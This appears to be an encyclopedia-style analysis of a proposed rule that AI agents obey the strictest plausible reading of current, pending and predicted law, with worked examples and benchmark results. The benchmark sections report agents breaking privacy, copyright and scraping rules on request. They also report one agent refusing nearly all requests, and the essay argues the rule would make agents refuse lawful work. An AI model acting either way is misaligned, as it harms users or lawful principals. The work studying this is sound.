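# Complying with the strictest plausible legal requirement as a precautionary AI policy

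## What does the rule tell an AI agent to do?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, writing software or buying things, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Many things people do at a computer are crimes or civil wrongs, so an agent that does whatever its principal asks may well break the law. Some legal scholars and AI researchers therefore want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. Under the strictest-plausible rule, a very cautious form of that proposal, an agent does only what every plausible legal requirement would allow. "Plausible" covers the harshest reading of existing law, bills that no legislature has passed and laws that forecasters merely expect.

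No published author appears to defend the rule in full. It is best understood as one end of the range of answers to an open design question. The rule is appealing because laws tend to arrive years after the technology they respond to (legal lag). In those years, AI could replace human work and judgement in many small steps, until people lose their collective ability to steer their institutions (gradual disempowerment). An agent that held back early might give legislatures more time to act. But "obey the strictest plausible law" is too vague to build as stated, so an engineer would have to make several choices first.

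### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues state the underlying idea most fully in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They focus on agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they think a legal definition should also cover less capable systems. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows instructions. This definition doesn't settle whether a loyal agent would break the law when doing so would help its principal.

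One possibility is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when the expected benefit outweighs the expected penalty. It avoids offences that are easy to detect and trace to its principal, but may commit others. A law-following AI, by contrast, refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to lawful ends, even when its principal would prefer otherwise.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, which works badly for rules that depend on judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the fact that language models can already read statutes and cases in ordinary prose with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, reason about it, notice when it changes and ask a lawyer in hard cases. The article makes its strongest case for AI agents in government, where penalties after the fact do little because legal immunities often shield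 officials and the state from lawsuits.

Their claim is also more modest than the name suggests. They want agents to follow a broad set of laws, but the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) matters most. Obeying the law against murder matters more than obeying the law against jaywalking, and they think requiring agents to obey every law may well be too burdensome. They are unsure how far the requirement should extend outside government and other high-stakes settings.

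### Why the law is often unclear

All of this would be simple if an agent could look up whether an act is legal. Often it can't.

The rule is hard to apply partly because much of the law requires only that people act "reasonably", without specifying what they should do. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how jurors judge someone who skipped a precaution. Jurors cared much more about how common the precaution was than about its cost or effectiveness, while most legal scholars would give more weight to cost and effectiveness. An agent that learned negligence law from the scholarship would therefore misjudge what a jury is likely to do.

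Other cases are unclear because nobody has tested them. Legislators wrote most statutes with humans in mind, and many offences depend on a mental state, such as intent, which courts have little experience finding in software. Sometimes the answer is hard to work out, and sometimes, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, the legal materials may not contain one. They add that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court that could settle them.

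The agent also needs to know whose law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building legal rules and methods into AI systems, lists the candidate locations: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. Who gets to choose among these is an open question, and legislators, courts, developers and users are all possibilities.

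Finally, the law changes as legislatures amend and repeal statutes and courts reinterpret them. Kolt and colleagues count this as a strength, since the ordinary political process updates the standards that a law-following agent must meet. They also concede that the law may lag far behind new kinds of AI, and that keeping a deployed system's legal knowledge up to date is a separate technical problem.

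### Two questions the rule would answer

O'Keefe and colleagues close their article with ten open research questions, and the strictest-plausible rule is a blunt answer to two of them.

They ask how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to violate the law. It could rely on its own best reading of the legal materials, but a capable agent might reason its way to a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, which could unsettle the legal order if many agents did the same. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalisation. They find it more appealing, though with reservations, to have the agent predict how a court would rule. Under the strictest-plausible rule, the agent does not have to choose between these methods, because any strict reading with a serious chance of being right counts against the act, whether or not the agent finds it persuasive.

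They also ask when an agent should be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. Their answer is "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws. We don't expect perfect compliance from people, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply to a given set of facts. Legal systems also probably need some disobedience to develop, because courts rarely get the chance to correct a rule that nobody tests.

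The Cambridge workshop tended toward the same view. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and traffic laws are the usual example. O'Keefe and colleagues mention work on the effects of moving from selective to comprehensive automated monitoring of online compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Rules that officials rarely enforce would start to have practical effects in situations where legislators may never have intended them to.

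The strictest-plausible rule would almost never allow an agent to do something that might be illegal, and it applies to the widest possible set of laws. The people who have done most to develop law-following AI doubt that agents should be held to such a strict standard even when the law is settled, so anyone who defends the rule needs an argument for why they should be.

### The rule as a formula

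Take all the acts open to an agent in some situation. Each candidate requirement *r* allows some of them and rules out the rest; call the set it allows *A(r)*. Each requirement also has a probability *p(r)*, the chance that it binds now or will come to bind by some date *T*. The plausibility threshold, *θ*, is the lowest probability at which a requirement counts. What remains open to the agent is the permitted set *P*:

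*P* = the intersection of *A(r)* over every *r* with *p(r)* ≥ *θ*

Under the formula, the agent may do something only if every counted requirement allows it. An ambiguous statute enters as several requirements, one for each reading, each with its own probability of being correct. Every requirement that clears the probability threshold constrains the agent equally, so a reading with a 20% chance of being right constrains it as much as one that is certain. The formula also doesn't account for how bad a breach would be, so it treats a paperwork rule the same as a homicide statute.

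The formula has three settings, and somebody has to choose all of them.

- **The threshold.** At 50%, the agent follows only requirements that are at least as likely as not to bind. At 1%, it follows long shots. At zero, any rule that anyone can imagine counts, and since one can imagine a rule against almost anything, the agent stops working. "Plausible" has no definite content until someone picks a number.
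- **The date.** If *T* is today, only law already in force can count. If *T* is ten years away, the agent must also consider what legislatures might do in a decade. The chance that a requirement binds at some point up to *T* can only stay level or rise as *T* moves later.
- **The list of jurisdictions.** It might hold one state, or every country in which an affected person lives.

Lowering the threshold, moving the date later and lengthening the list of jurisdictions all work by adding requirements, so none of them can give the agent more options. If the agent has a permitted set *P* and someone adds a requirement *r′*, the new permitted set is the overlap of *P* and *A(r′)*. Everything in that overlap was already in *P*, so the addition can shrink the set or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it.

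The rule is oddly asymmetric. An agent may have to comply today with a bill that would forbid something, even if the bill has only a 20% chance of passing. But if a bill would legalise something, the agent has to wait until it takes effect, even if it has a 90% chance of passing, because the old prohibition is still in force.

The formula can also produce a combination of laws that will never exist. Suppose a legislature is considering three rival bills on automated dismissal and will pass at most one of them. One would require a human review, another a month's notice and the third an outside audit. If each has a 10% chance of passing and the threshold is 5%, the agent has to satisfy all three, even though they can't all become law.

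The rule can also be too lax, because it applies the threshold to each requirement separately and an act may breach many. Suppose an act would breach twenty unrelated candidate requirements, each with a 4% chance of binding. None reaches the 5% threshold, so the agent goes ahead. Yet the chance that at least one of them binds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. A designer could reasonably fix this by limiting the overall probability that an act breaches any binding requirement, but that would be a different rule.

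### Three versions and one dismissal

The phrase "strictest plausible requirement" could describe at least three policies, each broader than the last. An agent might follow only the strictest plausible reading of current law. It might also follow pending law, meaning bills and draft rules that have been formally proposed but not adopted. Or it might add predicted law, meaning requirements that nobody has proposed yet but that a forecaster expects.

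A law that a legislature has adopted but not yet brought into force has a probability close to 1 for any *T* after its starting date. The two wider versions of the rule include such a law, but the current-law version leaves it out because it covers only what binds today.

An employer with staff in California and Germany might tell its agent to rank all the workers by performance and dismiss the lowest-ranked, with no human making the decision.

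Employment in California is generally "at will", so an employer may usually end it without giving a reason, although some reasons, such as race, are illegal. In Germany, the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job surely qualifies, but "solely" can be read in two ways. On a lenient reading, the decision is not solely automated if a manager signs the list. On a strict reading, it still is if the manager signs without looking into the individual cases, because the ranking was already the decision.

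The rest of the example is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the strict German reading has a 40% chance of being right, none of the GDPR's exceptions plausibly applies, and no current California rule, on any plausible reading, requires a human decision-maker. A bill in the California legislature would require a manager to independently review every dismissal that software recommends, and it has a 30% chance of being in force by *T*. (California's lawmakers have debated similar bills.) A forecaster also gives a 10% chance that by *T* Germany and California will both ban the use of software rankings in dismissals altogether. The threshold is 5%, and the agent applies each place's law to the workers there.

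| Version of the rule | What counts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Every plausible reading of law in force | Ranks everyone and dismisses the lowest-ranked Californians itself. In Germany, gives the ranking to a manager who must examine each case and decide |
| Current and pending law | The above, plus the California bill | Ranks everyone and dismisses nobody. Managers in both places examine each case and decide |
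| Current, pending and predicted law | The above, plus the forecast ban | Declines to rank anyone for dismissal |

California law is the same in every row, but an agent given the same instruction there on the same day may complete the dismissal, write a memo for a manager or refuse, depending on the row.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of version, so two companies could both announce that their agents obey predicted law and mean quite different things by it. If the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, the forecast ban no longer counts, and the agent gets identical instructions under the second and third versions. At 35%, the California bill no longer counts either, and under all three versions the agent dismisses Californians by itself and leaves the Germans to a manager.

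The list of jurisdictions can matter just as much. If the employer had told the agent to apply the law of every listed place to every worker, the German restriction would protect the California workers too, even under the current-law version of the rule.

Unlike a bill, a predicted law has no text for an agent to read, so someone has to guess what the law will say as well as how likely it is. The table doesn't show this further difficulty. In the formula, both *p(r)* and *A(r)* become forecasts. For example, "a ban on software rankings" might or might not cover a spreadsheet that sorts sales figures, and the agent's permitted set depends on whether it does.

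### Prohibitions and duties to act

All the requirements in the table forbid the agent to do something, or to do it without a human. Law also requires people to do things, but some of these duties are really conditions on doing something else. For example, if a German employer's staff have elected a works council to represent them, the employer must hear the council before every dismissal, so an agent can comply by dismissing nobody.

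Other duties require the agent to act. For example, a bill might require employers to tell workers whenever software has scored their performance. Suppose an employer already has such scores and doesn't want to tell the workers. If its agent treats the bill as binding, doing nothing would be a breach, so the agent would have to tell the workers against the employer's wishes because of a proposal that may never pass.

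If every legal requirement is a prohibition, an AI agent can always comply by doing nothing. A duty to act removes that option, and two conflicting duties can leave the agent with no permitted option.

The definition of law-following AI is about refusal. An agent that refuses a task because of a pending bill deprives its principal of a service, which the principal can often get elsewhere. An agent takes on much more power if it acts against its principal because of such a bill. The strictest-plausible rule is therefore much easier to defend if pending and predicted law can only restrain an agent, and only law in force can require it to act.

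### What developers already tell their models about law

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in 2024, included the instruction "Comply with applicable laws" and barred models from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity, with a note that legality can depend on where the developer and the user are. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the instruction was among the platform rules by February 2025, and those rules outrank anything a developer or user says. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of that October, separates a top tier of "root-level" rules from the defaults that users and developers can override.

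OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new text centres on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and that OpenAI says current models do not yet fully reflect it. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of instructions essentially unchanged. The stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more weight on preventing models from exposing private information or "violating applicable laws".

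An instruction to comply with applicable laws differs from the strictest-plausible rule. It doesn't cover bills or forecasts of future law, because neither is applicable law, and it doesn't require a model to adopt the strictest reading when the law is unclear. At most, it overlaps with the current-law version of the rule, and only where the law is reasonably settled.

OpenAI's text suggests that an agent should not obey predicted law. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI objects to a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because such a model replaces people's judgement with its own. OpenAI also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. That instruction is about users, not legislatures, but an agent that obeys predicted law likewise treats a legislature's predicted decision as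 already made. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different approach and presents *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as a chance to help powerful AI models "embody the best in humanity". The original 2023 constitution borrowed directly from legal and quasi-legal texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version does not, although they still count it among the documents that incorporate legal principles. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model trained on such a document might well balk at dismissing people by algorithm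 after weighing the act itself. The odds of a California bill becoming law would be one consideration among several, if the model considered them at all.

Neither company's approach comes close to the strictest-plausible rule, and written instructions are only a first step. Kolt and colleagues conclude that developers do not generally design current AI systems to comply with the law, and that few existing tests measure whether agents comply while they work. Even the current-law version of the rule would require much more than current practice.

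## Would strict compliance protect collective human control while the law catches up?

The risk of gradual disempowerment is probably the best reason for a rule that goes beyond settled law. The hope is that if AI agents held back early, people could still reverse any losses of control by the time their legislatures understood them.

There is something to this argument, but it supports a much smaller rule than the strictest-plausible one.

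### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The bigger reason it gives is that these systems have never been able to run without people. A government that badly failed its population would eventually run short of workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

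In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers mostly have money because somebody pays for their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the income goes elsewhere unless a government redistributes it, and businesses produce for whoever receives it. In the milder outcome, people are richer than they are now but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

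States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, have less reason to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives off taxes on AI profits to behave similarly. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A law-following agent would restore part of that check by refusing illegal orders, but it would carry out a lawful order that a human soldier might refuse as cruel.

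Culture depends on people more loosely. Ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat material themselves. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

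Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state cannot be relied on to rescue an unhealthy economy, because influence runs in every direction and nothing about it favours human interests. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes. Even a well-meant rescue can move the problem somewhere else. If a state supports its citizens out of taxes on AI profits, they no longer contribute the revenue that gave them leverage over it, and they also depend on it for their income.

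This argument is about incentives, with history as illustration, and the history is mixed. Norway is a major oil exporter and a robust democracy, and the usual explanation is that its institutions were already strong when it found oil. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is also a reason to want strong institutions in place before AI does most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

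They also argue that society can drift away from human interests even when every AI system does exactly what its user asked, so aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. This poses a difficulty for any rule addressed to individual agents, including the strictest-plausible rule. Unlike ordinary instruction-following, that rule sometimes requires the agent to refuse, but it still governs only one agent and one act at a time.

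### Why law comes late

David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change how it develops, but nobody yet knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms and households have organised themselves around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct later.

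The American legal scholar Gary Marchant called the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he gave two causes. Legislators tend to write statutes as if technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. For example, the US Congress passed a statute on electronic communications in 1986, when people rarely left email on a server for long. The statute gave messages older than 180 days weaker protection against government searches, and it still contained that distinction thirty years later.

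Kulveit and colleagues add that the lag favours automation. An employer who hires a person must pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while one who uses an AI system takes on few equivalent costs. Automation is therefore cheaper, while legislators decide what to do, than it would be if the law treated both alike.

### The case in five steps

Nobody seems to have published a full argument from these worries to the strictest-plausible rule. A fair reconstruction would go like this:

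1. People lose collective control mainly through steps that are lawful at the time.
2. The law that would restrict those steps usually arrives after them.
3. That later law would have forbidden some of the steps.
4. The steps it would have forbidden are hard to undo.
5. So agents should already hold back from anything that a plausible law would forbid.

The claim about lawful steps holds up well. It is legal for a firm to replace its analysts with software, for a politician to ask a chatbot what a bill should say, and for a lonely person to prefer an AI companion to a human one. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, worries similarly about AI agents, perhaps billions of them, making rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". An agent that obeyed only settled law would do little about any of this. (Some of the erosion will surely involve lawbreaking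 too, such as illegal surveillance, but ordinary law-following AI could deal with that without looking at bills or forecasts.)

Law usually lags behind technology, but there are exceptions. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, which stopped the agent from dismissing German workers in the earlier example, has forerunners in a French statute of 1978 and an EU directive of 1995. Legislators wrote those decades before an employer could hand a dismissal to a language model. The law in this area lacks clarity and enforcement, and the current-law version of the compliance rule already supplies some of both.

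Later law would almost certainly have forbidden some of the steps, since even one would be enough to make that true. In 2014, Dutch legislation authorised SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague halted it because the legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. An agent that followed the strictest plausible reading of the Convention would probably have refused to run SyRI from the start. But the Convention was already in force, so this is again a success for the current-law version of the policy.

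Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft began matching passengers with private drivers when, on a strict reading, taxi and charter rules often prohibited it. California's regulator fined several of them in 2012, and the next year created a new legal category that let them operate. An agent following the strictest plausible reading in 2012 would have declined to help with a service that the regulator soon accepted. The regulator may have accepted the service on its merits, or it may have given in because the companies already had so many customers, which is the kind of pressure that early restraint would prevent. An agent in 2012 couldn't have known which explanation would apply. The argument for strict compliance needs agents to pick out the right steps in advance, so it depends heavily on how accurately anyone can forecast law.

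The weakest claim is that the steps are hard to undo. An employer who lets software rank the staff can stop next month, and the Dutch government could switch SyRI off. Irreversible losses tend to come from many such steps together. Little changes if one firm stops hiring junior accountants, but if every firm does, there will be few senior accountants in fifteen years and no quick way to train more. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this can begin even before AI is good enough to do the work, because people stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. An agent that considers only a single hiring decision would miss this loss, because that decision is easy to reverse.

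Even if all the premises are true, they show only that agents should hold back from steps that are hard to undo and that later law would forbid. But the conclusion covers everything that any plausible law would forbid, including trivial steps that are easy to undo.

### What a year of waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains when there is value in holding back. It considers whether to develop a wild area. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it is gone. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value because it keeps both choices open. This option value exists even for a decision-maker who isn't risk-averse.

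Suppose a city is deciding whether to let AI agents handle disability claims. In this invented example, acting now brings a benefit of 5 in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that all goes well and the city gains 10 more, and a 20% chance that it loses its experienced caseworkers, can never again check the agents' decisions, and suffers an irreversible loss of 60.

Acting now: 5 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 1

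The result is positive, so a city choosing between acting now and never acting would go ahead. But suppose a year of study would reveal which outcome to expect. A city that waited would lose the first year's benefit, but it would then go ahead only if the study predicted a good outcome.

Waiting a year: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Waiting is better by 7. But if the city can repair the damage for 5, perhaps because it kept its caseworkers on other duties, acting now yields 5 + 8 − (0.2 × 5) = 12. Waiting still yields 8, so the city loses 4 by waiting. With these numbers, acting is better whenever the repair would cost less than 25.

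The calculation also assumes that the city learns something during the year. If it doesn't, it faces the same gamble as before, but without the first-year benefit. The gamble is then worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the city declines it and gets 0.

| Case | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss, and the year settles the question | 1 | 8 |
| Damage repairable for 5, and the year settles the question | 12 | 8 |
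| Irreversible loss, and the year teaches nothing | 1 | 0 |

Waiting can be the better choice even if the city might not learn the answer. If the probability that the year settles the question is *q*, waiting is worth 8*q*, so it is better than acting if *q* exceeds one in eight. This is a strong argument for patience when the step really is irreversible.

It is a much worse argument for the strictest-plausible rule, partly because the rule covers reversible and irreversible steps alike. Collingridge's dilemma adds to the problem, because people learn about a technology's harms largely by using it. If every agent declines to process claims, the city may know little more after a year than it did before. A trial in one willing town would help, but a rule that binds every agent would stop that too whenever a bill against automated claims looked plausible.

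Unlike the city in the calculation, which waits for facts and eventually gets them, an agent following the rule waits for a legislature that may never act. If the rule always looks ten years ahead, its end date moves forward every year, and a forecaster can nearly always find some restriction that might arrive within the next ten. The wait may then never end, and keeping an option open has no value if nobody ever gets to use it.

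### Precaution carries risks of its own

Strong versions of the precautionary principle tell regulators to block an activity until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. For example, a regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

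The same is true of collective control. An agent can help a tenant answer an eviction notice, explain a 400-page bill to a voter or help a union examine an employer's accounts. If the agent refuses because a proposed law would reserve such work for licensed professionals, people lose some of the ability to use their institutions that strict compliance was supposed to protect. Some strict laws also directly restrict protest and reporting, and an agent that obeyed them before it had to would do similar damage.

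The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that an unlimited precautionary principle fails, but tries to defend a limited one. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have. They must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must risk outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so the principle doesn't apply to every imaginable disaster.

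Permanent human disempowerment meets some of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability for it, and most people would find it unacceptable. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics about whether it is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people care a great deal about better medicine and higher incomes, which a cautious policy might delay. An agent's decision about whether to send a marketing email that a pending bill would ban meets hardly any of the conditions. Gardiner's reply therefore defends precaution for, at most, a short list of grave and irreversible steps.

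His conditions are about how serious and how realistic the harm is, but the formula includes neither. A disclosure-label bill may be nearly certain to pass yet prevent almost no harm, and there may be no bill to address a serious harm because no legislator has noticed it.

### What the rule would miss

A hospital's agent might start writing the discharge summaries that junior doctors used to write. Nobody has proposed a law against this, and a sensible forecaster wouldn't expect one. But if the same change happens in every hospital and every profession, people may lose the expertise they need to check what AI systems do. Strict compliance would not forbid any of the individual acts, at any workable threshold for what counts as a plausible law.

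A defender could reply that legislatures sometimes regulate totals, and that agents could obey such a law before it passes. The law might cap the share of some kinds of work that employers can automate, or require hospitals to keep a certain number of training posts. But an agent in one hospital can't see how close the whole country is to a cap, or know which agents should hold back. Somebody would have to keep a register and divide up the allowance. A public body could do that, but it would then be providing most of the protection.

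Law can also push towards automation. Kolt notes that a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated plans to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has a similar plan for regulations. He warns that AI systems might write standards of care that no human could meet, such as a duty to watch for an unfathomable number of risks. The strictest-plausible rule would make this worse, because the strictest requirement may be one that only a machine can satisfy. If one plausible standard of hospital care requires every patient to be monitored every second, a ward would have to rely on sensors rather than human nurses to comply.

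If pending and predicted law could only restrain agents, as suggested earlier, agents wouldn't have to act on a bill ordering employers to automate. That limit wouldn't help once the bill became law, or against a standard worded as a prohibition, such as "no ward may open without continuous monitoring". In some cases, a strict reading of human-rights law would still stop an agent from carrying out a statute that promotes automation, as it might have with SyRI.

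The rule also leaves legislatures to decide what counts as harmful. That makes sense only while they answer to the public, and gradual disempowerment could weaken legislatures along with other institutions. Politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which bills to pass and what existing law means. Kolt points out that an AI agent that can influence its own rules could loosen them. He mentions that Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists several Claude models as authors alongside five employees, though in that case people invited the models to help.

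The rule offers some resistance to a captured legislature, which can't free agents merely by proposing a permissive bill. It has to repeal the old prohibition, and even then agents would keep obeying as long as forecasters thought a later legislature might bring it back. But people who capture a legislature may want more restrictions, such as on their critics or competitors. Ordinary law would require them to win a vote first, but under the strictest-plausible rule, introducing a bill that looks likely to pass may be enough.

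Finally, users can switch to less strict agents. An employer whose agent refuses to rank the staff can buy one that will. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that don't, and strict agents would face the same competitive pressure. Suppose developers with 80% of the market adopt the rule, unwanted requests are spread evenly across the market, and half of the users who meet a refusal get another agent to do the task. The rule would then prevent 40% of the acts it was meant to prevent. The real figure could be lower, since the users with the most to gain are the most likely to switch.

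Restraint by only some developers could still slow the overall pace. Kolt expects most agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so a few developers could cover much of the market. The main gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's consent. A legislature could order every developer to adopt the rule, but one able to do so could usually restrict the dangerous steps directly.

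### Do agents obey the law when told to?

All of this depends on developers being able to make agents comply. The Dutch nonprofit Aithos uses a tool called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) to test whether agents do. LARA places a model in a simulated business with email, customer records, a web browser and a telephone, and gives the model a job that involves breaking the EU's AI Act or the GDPR. In one scenario, a telecom agent handling a routine upgrade has instructions to collect lifestyle data for advertisers. In another, an executive wants the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges reads the transcript and decides whether the agent took the prohibited action.

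In the first round, the twelve models' average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%. No model ever refused to exploit a confused elderly customer or to infer employees' emotions from their emails. Nobody had told the models to follow EU law, so a follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, gave them the jurisdiction, an explicit instruction to comply, the statutory text and worked examples of the specific breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model got above 39%.

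Readers of the follow-up quickly spotted a problem with its title. The deployer (the business using the agent) was telling the agent both to obey the law and to do something illegal. Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law* likewise reports that the agents couldn't complete their tasks without breaking EU rules. Another commenter replied that companies do behave like this, with the legal department writing the standing instructions and marketing then asking for something illegal. The critics are right that LARA doesn't show agents breaking the law on their own initiative. But this conflict is the case that matters for the strictest-plausible rule, because a law-following AI is supposed to refuse when its principal wants something illegal.

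The follow-up also compared the models' behaviour with their own developers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke xAI's in 79%. These scores deserve less weight than the legal ones because the policies are vague and no lawyer checked the scoring. Still, Claude's low rate suggests that a developer may be able to produce far more restraint than a deployer gets by writing instructions.

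*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) removed the conflict by always including a lawful option. Eleven models had to choose from 200 photographs to illustrate a web page, a T-shirt or an investor pitch. Half were public-domain images from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted stock photographs that looked much the same. An agent had to open a file's metadata to tell which kind it was. The models picked a copyrighted one in roughly 38% to 50% of runs when the request didn't mention copyright, and in 10% to 25% when it told them to respect intellectual property.

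Instructions clearly work better when the agent can obey the law and still give the user what they asked for. Even so, people responded to the reminder better than the agents did. With the neutral request, human participants chose restricted images about 36% of the time, much like the best models, but they almost never did so after the reminder. Hui and colleagues also examined 100 violations by hand. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In another quarter, it saw the copyright notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes assuming that the client already had a licence.

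They also told the agents not to worry about licences. The proprietary models then broke copyright less often than with the neutral request, possibly because the mention of licences made them more cautious. The open-weight models broke it more often, in up to 67% of runs for the worst of them. A user who wants to avoid a strict agent can therefore already switch to an open-weight model. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which checks every action an agent takes against rules drawn from regulations, finds that compliance often falls sharply under other kinds of pressure too, while task success stays high.

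The newest of these tests is the closest in structure to the strictest-plausible rule. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape popular websites, that is, to collect their content automatically. A site could prohibit this in its terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. These are website rules, not statutes, but breaking them can lead to a lawsuit. An agent could scrape lawfully only if both sources allowed it, which is the formula's intersection with two requirements.

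Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping. With a plain request, five of the six agents almost always scraped them anyway, and the sixth held back only 11% of the time. Links to the rules had little effect. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied in only 14% of cases. When agents gave a reason for a violation, about 70% of the time it was that robots.txt allowed scraping, and they disregarded the stricter terms of service. Pasting in the full text of the rules and warning of legal liability raised compliance to about 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 14% for Qwen3 Max.

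These agents had two short documents to check, both already in force. Under the full rule, an agent would have to find and combine every plausible reading of current law, every serious bill and a set of forecasts about laws that have no text yet. Newer models may well manage the two-document version, and Copyright-Bench tested only models from 2025 or earlier. But an agent can also score well on compliance without reading anything, by refusing almost every request. When Imperial and colleagues told the agents to ignore a site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it and 98.5% of the sites that didn't.

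## Should an agent treat bills and predicted laws as binding?

An agent usually should not treat bills and predicted laws as binding. A bill can be a good reason to warn its principal, but it is rarely a good reason to refuse a lawful task. Under the strictest-plausible rule, the agent has to refuse anyway if the bill is likely enough to pass. The recent history of AI law has several examples of what would result.

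### A bill that failed and came back

The invented California bill in the dismissal example closely resembles a real one, Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in December 2024. At first it wasn't about employment. A redlined draft from March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), strikes out the words "An act relating to technology" and adds a new part to the state's Labor Code. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists eight versions in under ten months, so an agent that obeyed the bill would have had to keep checking for the current version.

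The final version of the bill, published in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. It also required 30 days' written notice before an employer first used such a system for almost any decision about pay, schedules or promotion. Employers could not use customer ratings as a system's only or main input. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees.

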